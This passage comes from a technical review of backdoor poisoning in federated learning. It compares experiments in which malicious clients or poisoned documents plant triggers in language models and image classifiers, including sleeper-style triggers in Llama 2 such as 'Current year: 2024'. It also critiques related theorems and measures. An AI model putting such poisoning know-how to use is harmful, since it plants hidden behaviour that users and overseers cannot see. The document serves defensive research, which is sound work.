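Larger models might learn a backdoor from fewer examples and so make up for the dilution. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor's success still depended on the number of poisoned documents. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Success passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to such runs implies that reaching 80% success takes only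 about 17% more poisoned examples in the larger dataset, though they caution that other formulas could fit as well.

The number varied with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With 1,000 examples, the poison needed for 80% success rose from 20 examples to 90 when the team cut the rate to a sixteenth. Averaging over clients similarly shrinks a malicious update. Extra honest clients in the same round shrink it further before it reaches the model, whereas extra clean text in centralised training adds more steps without shrinking the poisoned ones.

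A rough sum shows when this makes the fraction matter. Suppose each malicious update would move the model a distance b towards the backdoor if the server applied it in full, and that nothing undoes the movement. Averaging over k equally weighted clients reduces it to b/k. In R rounds, a given client takes part Rk/N times on average, so M malicious clients move the model by

$$M \cdot \frac{Rk}{N} \cdot \frac{b}{k} = R\,\rho\,b$$

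For a fixed number of rounds, only the fraction of malicious clients matters. But if a larger federation trains for longer, so that each client still takes part E times, then R = EN/k and the total becomes EMb/k. With k fixed, this total depends on the number of malicious clients, not the fraction. The graph experiments match the first case. The language-model experiments resemble the second, with documents in place of clients and batches in place of rounds, because more text meant more steps and training still included every poisoned document.

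The sum treats all malicious updates as equally effective, which is doubtful. Souly and colleagues found that putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised the total number needed for the attack to succeed. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. If the same holds in a federation, ten malicious updates in one round would achieve less than ten spread over ten rounds, because the server merges updates from the same round into a single step. The sum also leaves out the honest training between attacks, which can gradually remove a backdoor.

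Neither study kept the malicious clients and their data fixed while adding honest clients with new data, which would separate the effect of the malicious fraction from the effect of the number of malicious clients. The better predictor of attack success probably depends on how long training runs. Sun and colleagues describe a realistic federation of phones as having at least ten million clients, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. Even at 1,000 per round, ten million phones would need 10,000 rounds to take part once each. If training stops well before that, most malicious phones never send an update, and the fraction is the better predictor.

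## Measured curves of attack success against the malicious fraction

In published experiments, backdoors work better as more clients are malicious, but the number needed varies widely. In some settings the attack success rate exceeds 50% with one malicious client in a hundred, while in another it does not exceed 50% even when half of the clients are malicious. The steepest reported rises come from language models fine-tuned by ten clients, and one of the most gradual comes from an image classifier also trained by ten clients.

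### Steep rises with ten clients

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, on two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Training ran for 100 rounds, and each client made one pass through its data per round. The trigger was either "Firstly" or nonsense strings such as "cf". The rise in attack success described at the start, from under 1% with one affected client to over 60% with four, appeared on both collections.

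Those two figures alone would fit a straight line, with each client after the first adding about 20 percentage points, and the team writes that success "gradually increases" without a defence. In its runs with poisoned data at all ten clients, success reached 93% to 99.5%, depending on the model, the questions and the trigger. So the first client adds less than 1 point, the next three add about 20 each on average, and the last six about 6 each. This is roughly an S-curve, flatter at both ends, but a jump somewhere between one and four clients would fit the same figures.

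Accuracy on ordinary questions was modest but stayed "relatively stable" during the rise. With all ten clients affected, the models correctly answered 44% to 47% of ordinary TriviaQA questions and about 30% of ordinary SimpleQuestions questions.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2, also with LoRA and ten clients, all of which took part in every round. The team tested each of its five attacks on about 100 prompts. Under plain averaging, the attack success rates were:

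| Attack | Trigger | One client | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" | 13% | 15% | 73% | 71% |
| CTBA | Three words together | 37% | 24% | 62% | 92% |
| MTBA | Any one of three words | 0% | 2% | 20% | 53% |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | 0% | 2% | 31% | 44% |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" | 0% | 36% | 4% | 81% |
| Mean | | 10% | 16% | 38% | 68% |

The last column comes from the paper's main results on making the model produce insults, and the other columns appear to use the same task. The main text gives 20 rounds of training and the appendix gives 10, so the last column may also reflect longer training.

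The BadNets row looks most like a threshold. Success hardly changes between one malicious client and two, climbs 57 points with the third and then stops rising. The small number of test prompts cannot explain the jump, because it makes each rate uncertain by only 7 to 9 points. But the other attacks do not jump at the same place, and their mean rises fairly smoothly.

Variation between training runs is a more serious problem. VPI succeeded on 36% of triggered prompts with two malicious clients but only 4% with three, when the model gave the attacker's output slightly more often without the trigger than with it. Another sweep by the same team, which varied the share of poisoned data at each malicious client, roughly indicates the size of this variation. MTBA succeeded on 26% of prompts when the clients poisoned 40% of their data, 53% at 50% (the main result), and 34% at 60%. If more poison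 never weakens an attack, runs must differ by about 20 points for reasons other than the share of poisoned data. A smooth S-curve through 6%, 27%, 59% and 70% comes within 14 points of every BadNets figure, so the apparent jump could be a steep but smooth rise plus chance.

The second sweep also bears on whether clients or poisoned examples matter more. Its detection figures imply four malicious clients. When they poisoned a fifth of their data, BadNets succeeded on 57% of prompts, against 15% for two clients that poisoned half of theirs. If all clients hold equally many examples, the four clients had less poison in total, 8% of the training set against 10%. For CTBA the comparison goes the other way, with 16% for four clients and 24% for two. CTBA's own jump came when four clients raised their poisoned share from 20% to 40%, which took success from 16% to 84%. (The paper's text puts the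 average of the five attacks at the 20% share at 38%, but the figures in its table average 28%.)

It is also doubtful whether these models still worked normally. Chen and colleagues did not measure clean accuracy in the sweep, but counted how often the attacker's output appeared without the trigger, which was at most 5% of the time with one to three malicious clients. In a separate test of general text quality, however, the model trained with plain averaging had a perplexity of about 256,000, compared with 353 under their own defence. Guessing uniformly among the 32,000 word pieces in Llama 2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000. The BadNets jump is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor can appear suddenly in a model that otherwise still performs normally.

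### A gradual rise and a nearly complete one

The clearest gradual curve comes from Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, a tutorial experiment on recognising sketches. They first trained a small image classifier centrally on ten classes of drawings. Ten clients with uneven data then trained only its last layer, 12,810 parameters or 1.3% of the network, for 50 rounds. Malicious clients added a 32-pixel white pattern to a fifth of their drawings and labelled those drawings as donuts.

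| Malicious fraction | Share of all training data poisoned | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4% | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 6.8% | 21.9% | 97.3% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 31.3% | 97.1% |
| 1.0 | 20.0% | 54.7% | 96.8% |

Final clean accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, measured on the same models as the attack success. About 80% of the test drawings had also been in the central training set, so the measured loss may be too small. Even so, this is better evidence of stable clean accuracy than the language-model experiments provide.

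The first malicious client adds only 0.3 points to attack success, the next two add about 11 points each, and every further client adds about 5. Success increases 30-fold between ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, although nothing about the curve suggests a threshold. A large ratio mostly reflects a starting value near zero, so the sixtyfold increase in the trivia experiment is weak evidence of a transition, and the number of points each client adds is a better guide.

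Each row is a single run with its own choice of malicious clients. The three malicious clients at ρ = 0.3 held 34% of the training data, and only one of them was also among the five at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, success was still rising when training stopped, from 27% to 31% in the last ten rounds, so longer training would raise the curve and could change its shape. The frozen layers may also have slowed the backdoor, because the last layer can only use trigger features that the earlier layers already detect.

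Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested label flipping, an attack without a trigger in which malicious clients label ordinary circles as donuts. Success rose and fell as the malicious fraction ρ grew, because the circles were unevenly spread over the clients. It was 0.6% at ρ = 0.1, 12.6% at 0.3, 0.6% at 0.5 and 97.8% when every client was malicious. The three malicious clients at ρ = 0.3 held 64% of all circles, while the five at ρ = 0.5 held only 21%.

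Attack success rises monotonically and very steeply with the share of circles that have false labels. It stays at its background level up to a share of 21%, then reaches 12.6% at a share of 64% and 97.8% at 100%. Plain averaging here roughly minimises the error over all clients' pooled data, which favours the false label only when most circles carry it. The same runs can therefore give a disordered curve when a different quantity is on the horizontal axis.

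*CACTUS* (2026) covers a similar range of malicious fractions, with clients that classify recordings of spoken words and exchange models directly, without a central server. The poisoned examples keep their correct labels, which makes them harder to spot. Attack success rose from 1.1% at ρ = 0.1 to 98.8% at ρ = 0.7, while clean accuracy stayed between 95.9% and 96.3%. These figures are averages over nine rules for combining the models, several of which limit unusual updates. If each rule failed abruptly at a different fraction, the average would still climb in small steps, so the averaged curve is weak evidence of the shape under any one rule.

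### One, four and fourteen attackers among a hundred

In *SoK*, a survey of distributed backdoor attacks with its own experiments, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) used 100 clients, which let them test a malicious fraction of 1%. The server drew ten clients at random in each round and weighted their updates equally. Training began from an honestly trained model, and the attack lasted 200 rounds. In that time, one attacker would send about 20 poisoned updates, four would send about 80 and fourteen about 280. The attackers did not scale their updates.

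The team repeated every setting with five random seeds. Each seed used the same clients, data and sampling sequence for one attacker as for four, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding attackers. The trigger was a group of four short bars in a corner of the image. At the end of the attack, the mean success rates and their standard deviations over seeds were:

| Data and model | One attacker | Four attackers |
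|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simple network | 87% ± 13 | 99% ± 1 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 42% ± 25 | 92% ± 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, simple network | 64% ± 29 | 98% ± 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, convolutional network | 30% ± 26 | 94% ± 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 | 52% ± 7 | 87% ± 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG-11 | 46% ± 11 | 81% ± 4 |

In every row, the first attacker adds more to attack success than each of the next three does on average. For ResNet-18, the first adds about 50 points and the next three add about 12 each. These diminishing returns are the opposite of a flat start followed by a jump. If there is a flat start, it lies below 1%, which can't be tested with 100 clients because a single attacker is already 1% of them.

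Fourteen attackers did better still. Compared with a single attacker, they raised success by 49 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and by 75 points on Fashion-MNIST with the convolutional network. After a further 100 rounds without attackers, the gaps were 58 and 83 points. (Lian and colleagues seem to have used a separate set of single-attacker runs here, because adding these gains to the figures in the table would give more than 100%.)

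The survey compares a larger group of attackers with a single one in 30 combinations of data, model, schedule and time of measurement. The average gain ranged from 7.5 points on MNIST, where a single attacker already succeeded more than 90% of the time, to 83.4 points with the fourteen attackers after 100 honest rounds. All five seeds showed an improvement in every combination, so the direction of the effect is beyond reasonable doubt. Its size is much less certain, since on Fashion-MNIST with the simple network, adding the same number of attackers raised success by 11 points in one seed and 73 in another.

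Adding attackers also adds poisoned updates, and a separate test suggests that the number of updates matters more than the number of attackers. In that test, attackers scaled up their updates and took part at fixed times. One attacker who sent four poisoned updates finished with an attack success rate 3.5 points higher than four attackers who sent one each. After 100 honest rounds, the single attacker's rate was 6.1 points lower. A curve plotted against the number of malicious clients may therefore mainly show the effect of the number of malicious updates.

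Clean accuracy did not collapse in these experiments. ResNet-18 started from an honest model with about 83% accuracy and finished at 85.7% with four attackers. The attack could still have reduced accuracy slightly, since ordinary training would probably have improved the model anyway.

### Runs that either succeed or fail

In several of the settings Lian and colleagues tested, the backdoor took hold with some seeds and failed with others. The split was clearest in the distributed attack, where each of the four attackers used one bar of the trigger. On MNIST with the convolutional network, the mean success rate was 36% with a standard deviation of 49 points. Two runs near 90% and three near zero would give those figures. When neighbouring attackers shared a bar, the mean was 79% and the standard deviation 40 points, which fits four runs near 97% and one near 6%.

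All of these runs used four attackers, so the split does not show what happens as the malicious fraction rises. The outcome depended on the amount of local training. Most runs in this setting failed when attackers made two passes through their data per round, but at least four out of five succeeded with four or six passes.

Attackers who used the whole trigger had more consistent results. Of 60 models trained with four such attackers, 57 reached an attack success rate of 80%. With one attacker, the results varied widely but did not clearly form two groups. On Fashion-MNIST with the convolutional network, the gains from adding three attackers imply that a single attacker succeeded less than 9% of the time with one random seed and roughly half the time with another.

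Chance differences in how often the server picked the attacker cannot fully explain the variation between seeds. Under random selection, a single attacker takes part in an average of 20 out of 200 rounds, with a standard deviation of about four. Lian and colleagues also ran a 20-round attack in which the attacker took part in every round, and so sent exactly 20 updates in every seed. The standard deviation of attack success across seeds on the same setting was 34 points, compared with 26 under random selection. The seeds must differ in something else that matters, such as the data the attacker holds or the model from which training starts.

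Such hidden differences could split the runs into two groups without any bistability. An experimenter could test this by starting two runs with the same data and the same attackers, one with a strong backdoor already in the model and one with a weak backdoor. If both runs ended at the same success rate, the two groups would reflect differences between set-ups rather than two stable outcomes.

### Earlier results with thousands of clients

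Two older studies used federations much closer in size to a real one. Both used handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. Sun and colleagues mainly compared malicious fractions of 3.3% and 0.33%, or about 112 and 11 attackers. They concluded that attack success depends largely on this fraction and weakens below 1%. Because the attackers used model replacement, a single attack could overwrite most of the model, but at 0.33% honest clients had about nine rounds between attacks to undo the damage. The curve thus depends on both the number of attackers and how quickly the backdoor fades.

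Sun and colleagues also varied the number of writers whose 7s the model was to misread. The backdoor task became harder as this number grew from 10 to 50, so a backdoor that covers more writers would probably need a larger malicious fraction.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) found that attack success rose with the malicious fraction when the server limited every update to 1.5 times the median size in the round. Attackers took part in every round, and the percentages of malicious clients are shares of that round's clients. When the attackers wanted the model to read ordinary 7s as 1s, success was close to zero with up to 6.6% malicious clients (two in 30) and above 50% with 26.7% (eight in 30). For CIFAR-10 photographs, with 40 of 100 clients taking part in each round, success was low with up to 5% malicious clients and exceeded 50% when half were malicious.

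Without the server's limit, one attacker in every round achieved more than 95% success on digits and more than 80% on photographs. In the digit experiment, the limit therefore moved the rise in attack success from below 3.3% of clients to somewhere between 6.6% and 26.7%. In the two most similar experiments on plain averaging, Sun and colleagues and Lian and colleagues also found substantial success when a few per cent of clients or fewer were malicious.

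The choice of target made almost as much difference as the limit. Lycklama and colleagues tried European-style 7s, which are rare in the honest clients' data. With the limit in place and one attacker in every round, success on these passed 50% after 75 rounds. It never reached 10% on ordinary 7s, where honest clients' correctly labelled examples counteract the attack. Adding an artificial pixel pattern to ordinary 7s raised success by more than 85 percentage points, because honest clients have no examples with that pattern. A server operator who tested only ordinary 7s could conclude that 3.3% malicious clients are harmless and greatly underestimate the risk from a pixel trigger.

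### The curves side by side

The table gives success at each stated malicious fraction. For Lycklama and colleagues, the fraction refers to the clients in each round.

| Experiment | Clients | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Runs per setting | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, factual questions | 10 | 0.1: under 1%; 0.4: over 60%; 1.0: 93–99.5% | Roughly stable | Not stated | S-curve in outline; a jump is possible |
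| Chen and colleagues, BadNets | 10 | 0.1: 13%; 0.2: 15%; 0.3: 73%; 0.4: 71% | Not measured in the sweep | Not stated | Apparent jump |
| Chen and colleagues, mean of five attacks | 10 | 0.1: 10%; 0.2: 16%; 0.3: 38%; 0.4: 68% | Not measured in the sweep | Not stated | Accelerating rise |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, drawings | 10 | 0.1: 0.7%; 0.3: 22%; 0.5: 31%; 1.0: 55% | 96.8–97.6% | 1 | Gradual after a flat start |
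| *CACTUS*, spoken words | Not stated | 0.1: 1.1%; 0.7: 98.8% | 95.9–96.3% | Average of nine rules | Large rise, shape unclear |
| Lian and colleagues, clothing, convolutional network | 100 | 0.01: 30%; 0.04: 94% | Not stated | 5 | Levelling off |
| Lian and colleagues, photographs, ResNet-18 | 100 | 0.01: 52%; 0.04: 87% | 85.7% with four attackers | 5 | Levelling off |
| Sun and colleagues, digits | 3,383 | Weaker below 0.01 | Not stated | Not stated | Too few fractions to tell |
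| Lycklama and colleagues, digits, limited updates | 3,383 | Up to 0.066: near 0%; 0.267: over 50% | Little affected by the limit | Not stated | Rise after a flat start |

Attack success rises at different malicious fractions in different experiments. It passes 50% at about 0.01 for ResNet-18, between 0.2 and 0.3 for BadNets, and between 0.5 and 1 for the drawings. The results still differ when measured by the poisoned share of the training data. A single attacker against ResNet-18 poisoned about 8% of its own data, or roughly 0.08% of all the data in the federation. The drawing experiment needed between 10% and 20%, more than a hundred times as much.

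None of these sweeps shows a narrow rise. BadNets, the steepest curve in the table, levelled off at about 72%, so 10% and 90% of its final height are success rates of about 7% and 65%. Its success rate was already above 7% with one malicious client and reached 65% between two and three. The width of the rise is therefore more than 0.1 and less than 0.3, which is wide because it is similar in size to the critical fraction.

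Some sweeps do not cover the steep part of the curve. The sweep in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* starts at a malicious fraction of 10%, where the attack is already strong. A sweep run with a defence may end before the rise begins. With the defence in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, attack success averaged only 8% when five of the ten clients in each round were malicious, although it was 14% in the final round.

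A single run at each fraction can also create a jump where none exists. Suppose each run either succeeds completely or fails completely, and the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% with one, two, three and four malicious clients. The average outcome then rises in a straight line. But with one run per setting, there is a 54% chance that the results will show a clean step, where every run up to some number of malicious clients fails and every run above it succeeds. In most of the remaining cases, success goes up and down as malicious clients are added, much as it did for VPI.

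When half of runs succeed, the mean of five runs per setting has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Reducing this to 10 points takes 25 runs. An experiment with 100 clients could use 25 runs per setting to test every number of attackers from one to ten, starting at 1%, where Lian and colleagues found the first large gain. Testing below 1% would require more than 100 clients.

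## Aligned malicious updates and the minimum number of clients

In a plain average, a tenth of the clients has about a tenth of the weight, but the directions of their updates may explain how such a small group can plant a backdoor. An update lists one change for each parameter, so it is a vector with a length and a direction. If the malicious updates all point the same way, averaging keeps their common direction. Honest clients with varied data send updates that point in many directions and partly cancel. A minority could then supply most of the average's movement in one direction, while the honest majority determines its movement in the others.

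Suppose k equally weighted clients each send an update of length 1. The m malicious updates are identical, and every honest update is at right angles to every other update. The malicious part of the average then has length m/k, and by Pythagoras's theorem the honest part has length √(k − m)/k. The malicious part is longer once m exceeds √(k − m), which requires at least 3 malicious clients out of 10, 10 out of 100 or 32 out of 1,000.

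The success of Chen and colleagues' BadNets attack also jumped at three malicious clients out of ten, but this sum does not predict a jump. With one, two, three and four malicious clients among ten, the malicious part is 0.33, 0.71, 1.13 and 1.63 times as long as the honest part, with no abrupt change as the ratio passes 1. More clients would not sharpen the change either. For small fractions the ratio is about ρ√k, so a larger federation shifts the curve to lower fractions without narrowing it relative to the critical fraction.

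### Evidence on the directions of updates

Honest updates cancel in some experiments. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) compared the updates of 50 clients per round on text from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity was close to 0, and the averaged update shrank with the square root of the number of clients, so four times as many clients halved its length. When clients took one training step per round, the length fell only slightly as the number of clients grew, so the cancellation depends on the amount of local training as well as on varied data.

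A little agreement among honest clients limits the effect. A lemma in *FedPCD* (2026) implies that if every update has a cosine similarity of at least γ with some common direction, the length of the average update is at least γ times the average length of the updates. If γ is 0.3 for the honest clients, the average of their updates is at least 0.3 times the updates' average length, however many honest clients there are. Malicious updates of the same length then need more than 23% of the total weight to outweigh the honest updates.

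Clients can also agree more on one part of an update than on another. LoRA, the method used in the language-model experiments with steep curves, represents each weight change as a product of two small matrices, B and A. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CF-LoRA*, trained a sentiment classifier on 12 clients and found that the A matrices stayed similar while the B matrices diverged rapidly as the data became more uneven. But the steep rise in the trivia experiment came with IID data, where honest clients should agree most. Chen and colleagues also found the lowest attack success at their most uneven setting, where this explanation predicts the highest.

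The evidence that malicious updates share a direction is weaker than many papers on defences assume. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) found that attackers' updates were highly similar and honest ones highly dissimilar, but the attackers all held the same poisoned data and each honest client held a different single class, which almost guarantees that result. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, found that when attackers poison their own varied data, the malicious updates are about as scattered in angle as the honest ones. In a test with uneven data and one attacker, *Coward* (2025) found a malicious update slightly shorter than most and unremarkable in direction.

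These findings are compatible if the malicious updates share only a small component. *FedSurrogate* (2026) reports that malicious clients push certain layers of the network towards the backdoor while honest clients do not. Most of a malicious update may be ordinary learning, which varies from client to client and hides the shared component in comparisons of whole updates.

### Cancelling is different from opposing

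A backdoor does not need the malicious part of the average to be the longest. Suppose each malicious update moves the model a distance g in the backdoor direction and each honest update moves it back by h on average. The average then moves the model by

$$\rho\,g - (1-\rho)\,h$$

If h is zero, even one malicious client moves the model towards the backdoor, however far the honest clients move it in other directions. Having fewer attackers slows this movement, but there is no critical fraction below which it stops. If h is positive, the model moves towards the backdoor only when the malicious fraction ρ exceeds h/(g + h), and moves away from it below that value. Honest clients may resist the backdoor together even if their updates cancel out in every other direction.

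Lachnit and Karame consider malicious and honest gradients that are equally long and exactly opposite. The malicious updates outweigh the honest ones when ρr > 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of malicious clients and r is their learning rate divided by that of honest clients. This requires more than half the clients to be malicious when the learning rates are equal, but only more than a tenth when r = 9. Lachnit and Karame expect real updates to conflict in at least some dimensions.

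The opposite extreme is a direction that clean data do not use at all. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one poisoned example can then plant a backdoor in a linear model without changing its answers on clean data. For their linear classifier, the poisoned example has to be longer than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right)$$

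Here n is the size of the training set, R is the greatest length of a clean example, τ limits how closely any clean example aligns with the poisoned direction, and C sets how heavily training errors count. With τ = 0 the required length is 1/√C, whatever the number of clean examples. With any overlap it grows roughly in proportion to n. (The result does not carry over directly to federated averaging, because the classifier's training adds up the errors on all examples, whereas an average dilutes each client's contribution. The attacker may also make the trigger much stronger at test time than in training.)

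### The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio

Zhao and colleagues try to measure the shared direction during training. They treat an affected client's update as a weighted mix of two parts plus noise:

$$\text{update}_k \approx \lambda\,\text{backdoor}_k + (1-\lambda)\,\text{task}_k + \text{noise}_k$$

The backdoor term is what client k learns from triggered questions, and the task term is what it learns from ordinary ones. The weight λ is the effective contribution of the poisoned examples. The team assumes that the backdoor terms of different clients point in nearly the same direction. In each round it estimates this direction by subtracting the mean update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients and scaling the difference to length 1:

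$$\hat v = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) compares the part of the averaged update along this direction with everything else in it:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta_{\text{global}})\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{global}} - \text{Proj}_{\hat v}(\Delta_{\text{global}})\rVert^2}$$

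If the average moves the model 1 unit along the estimated direction and 3 units in other directions, the BSNR is 1/9. In each run, the BSNR rose quickly, peaked and slowly declined. The peak's height grew nearly linearly with ρ up to ρ = 0.5, then fell nearly linearly. The peak came earlier when more clients were affected.

Zhao and colleagues state that the BSNR is proportional to ρ in the rising half. Their formula would ordinarily give something else. Let D be the length of the difference between the two group means, s the part of the clean mean that already lies along the estimated direction, and T the length of the rest of the clean mean. With equally weighted clients, the averaged update is the clean mean plus a step of length ρD along the estimated direction, so

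$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{(s + \rho D)^2}{T^2}$$

If s is zero and D and T stay fixed, the projection is proportional to ρ. The BSNR uses the square of the projection, so it grows with ρ². Its peak would then be 25 times as high at ρ = 0.5 as at ρ = 0.1, compared with five times if it were proportional to ρ.

This formula could still produce a nearly straight line in at least two ways. First, if s were half of D, the values at ρ = 0.1 to 0.5 would be in the ratio 36 : 49 : 64 : 81 : 100, which looks almost straight but would not reach zero without poisoning. Second, T could differ between runs. With more affected clients, the peak comes earlier in training, when ordinary updates are probably longer. If T² at the peak were five times as large for ρ = 0.5 as for ρ = 0.1, growth with the square of ρ would become growth in proportion to ρ. Separate figures for s, D and T would show which happened.

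The estimated direction also mixes the backdoor with the ordinary task. Affected clients learn more of the backdoor but less of the task, so subtracting the clean mean leaves the backdoor term minus the task term. If these terms are equally long and at right angles, λ is 0.1 and there is no noise, the BSNR starts at 1 when almost no clients are affected and falls to 0.81 at ρ = 0.5, even though the backdoor's part in the average grows steadily. The measured rise suggests that the real terms were not like this, but the example shows that the ratio need not rise with the backdoor.

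Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall beyond ρ = 0.5 to measurement error. Only a few clean clients remain, so their mean becomes an unstable reference, and the estimated direction gets worse even though the true signal does not weaken. This is reasonable, but it does not easily explain why the fall begins at 0.5. The noise in the difference between two group means is smallest when the groups are equal in size. If that noise dominates the estimate, the estimated direction captures a share of the true signal proportional to ρ(1 − ρ). Multiplying this by the signal's own factor of ρ² gives ρ³(1 − ρ), which peaks at ρ = 0.75. An earlier peak would need another cause, such as a backdoor term that shrinks sooner because the model learns the backdoor faster.

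Attack success, meanwhile, keeps rising past 0.5 and exceeds 90% when all ten clients are affected. The same BSNR can therefore correspond to quite different success rates on either side of the peak.

A near-linear signal cannot by itself produce a jump in attack success. As ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a signal proportional to ρ grows fourfold and one proportional to ρ² grows sixteenfold, but both increase smoothly. If success jumps, the cause must be how the model turns the signal into outputs or how the signal accumulates over rounds.

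### The CollaPois theorem

An attacker can also design the malicious updates to point the same way. In Lai and colleagues' CollaPois attack, the attacker first trains a complete backdoored model X on the compromised clients' pooled data. When the server sends out its current model θ, each compromised client skips local training and returns ψ(X − θ), the step from θ to X shortened by a random factor ψ between a and b. All malicious updates in a round therefore have the same direction and differ only in length.

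The theorem gives a minimum number of compromised clients for this attack:

$$|C| \;\geq\; \frac{2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}{a + b + 2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}\;|N|$$

|C| is the number of compromised clients and |N| the number of all clients. The random factor ψ is uniformly distributed between a and b, so its mean is (a + b)/2. Each honest client's update makes an angle β with the line along which the malicious updates pull. These angles follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both in radians.

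The bound comes from a tug-of-war along that line. If all updates have the same length before the factor ψ, each compromised client pulls towards X with an average strength of (a + b)/2. In the worst case, all honest clients pull the other way, each with strength cos β. The proof replaces the cosine by its approximation for small angles, 1 − β²/2, whose mean is 1 − (μ² + σ²)/2. With ρ = |C|/|N|, the malicious side holds its own if

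$$\rho\cdot\frac{a+b}{2} \;\geq\; (1-\rho)\left(1 - \frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying by 2 and solving for ρ gives the theorem. The theorem makes sense only if β is the angle from the direction opposite to the attack, so that β = 0 means direct opposition. The paper instead defines β as the angle from the malicious direction, which would mean that an honest client with a small β helps the attacker.

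Lai and colleagues' experiments use factors between 0.9 and 1, so a + b = 1.9. The last column of the table replaces the approximation with the exact average of the cosine:

| Mean angle μ | Standard deviation σ | Minimum by the theorem | Minimum with the exact cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct opposition) | 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 1.0 radian (57°) | 0.2 | 34% | 36% |
| 1.2 radians (69°) | 0.2 | 21% | 27% |
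| 1.4 radians (80°) | 0.1 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 1.5 radians (86°) | 0.1 | Below zero | 7% |

The theorem's approximation fails at angles near 90°, where it predicts that the attacker needs the fewest clients. At 80° it puts the minimum at 1.6% of clients, about a tenth of the correct figure. From about 81° it gives a negative number, which is no use as a minimum, although honest clients still resist until the angle reaches 90°. This range matters in practice because high-dimensional updates that are nearly at right angles to one another may well be nearly at right angles to the attack too.

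The theorem's definition of success is also much weaker than a high attack success rate. Lai and colleagues count a round as successful if it moves the model closer to X, but a model that moves closer may still ignore the trigger. Their condition doesn't even guarantee that the model moves closer. For example, if X is 10 units away and the average update moves the model 0.1 units towards X and 2 units sideways, the model ends up 10.1 units away.

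The bound also does not imply that the backdoor starts working abruptly at the minimum number of clients. Lai and colleagues describe the combined goal of all clients as a sum of squared distances from the shared model to each client's target, which is X for a compromised client and its own best model for an honest one. The plain mean of these targets minimises the sum. When a fraction ρ of clients is compromised, the mean lies a fraction ρ of the way from the average honest model to X, so 1% of compromised clients shift it by 1% of that distance and 2% by 2%.

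A second theorem in the paper states that the shared model settles close to X, and the theorem does not include the number of compromised clients. The proof assumes that the shared model moves by a full malicious update, apart from a small error. In a plain average where compromised clients have 1% of the weight, they contribute only about 1% of such an update, so the error would not be small.

### Attacks that succeed below the minimum

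Lai and colleagues tested CollaPois on short texts from 5,600 clients and on FEMNIST characters from about 3,400 writers. They compromised 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of clients, and acknowledge in an appendix that these fractions are below the theorem's minimum. Yet attack success on FEMNIST averaged 91% with 1% of clients compromised. With the exact cosine, the minimum would be 1% only if honest updates were on average about 89.4° from direct opposition, which is almost no opposition.

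Given these results, the theorem is only a worst-case guarantee. It gives a number of compromised clients that is enough when all honest clients' updates oppose theirs, and fewer can be enough otherwise. It also assumes a single round in which every client takes part. In the experiments, each client had a 1% chance of taking part in a round, so with 1% of clients compromised, about 71% of FEMNIST rounds contained no compromised client. The attackers could not have moved the model towards X in those rounds, so the attack must have built up over the others.

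The results at the three fractions do not form a usable curve. With 0.5% of clients compromised and defences in place, attack success averaged 86% among the quarter of honest clients that the attack affected most. At 0.1%, the same average seems to be 75%. The team chose this quarter by a score that includes attack success, so both figures overstate the effect on a typical client. At 1%, the 91% figure is an average over all clients, with no defence in place. The success rates on short texts are also hard to interpret, because the formula counts inputs that already belong to the target class.

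The unevenness of the data made little difference to success, which was 83% at α = 0.01, the most uneven setting, and 80% at α = 100. The direction agrees with the theory, but the theorem suggests a large change in the number of clients needed. A comparison between clients fits the idea of opposition better. On FEMNIST, success averaged 98% among the most affected 1% of honest clients, whose label mix was closest to the attacker's, and 32% in the least affected half, whose label mix was furthest from it. Clients with data like the attacker's probably send updates that resist the attack less.

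An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers shows better how alignment changes the curve. Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?*, used a similar attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Instead of averaging models, the server trained a network that generates a separate model for each client. Average attack success was:

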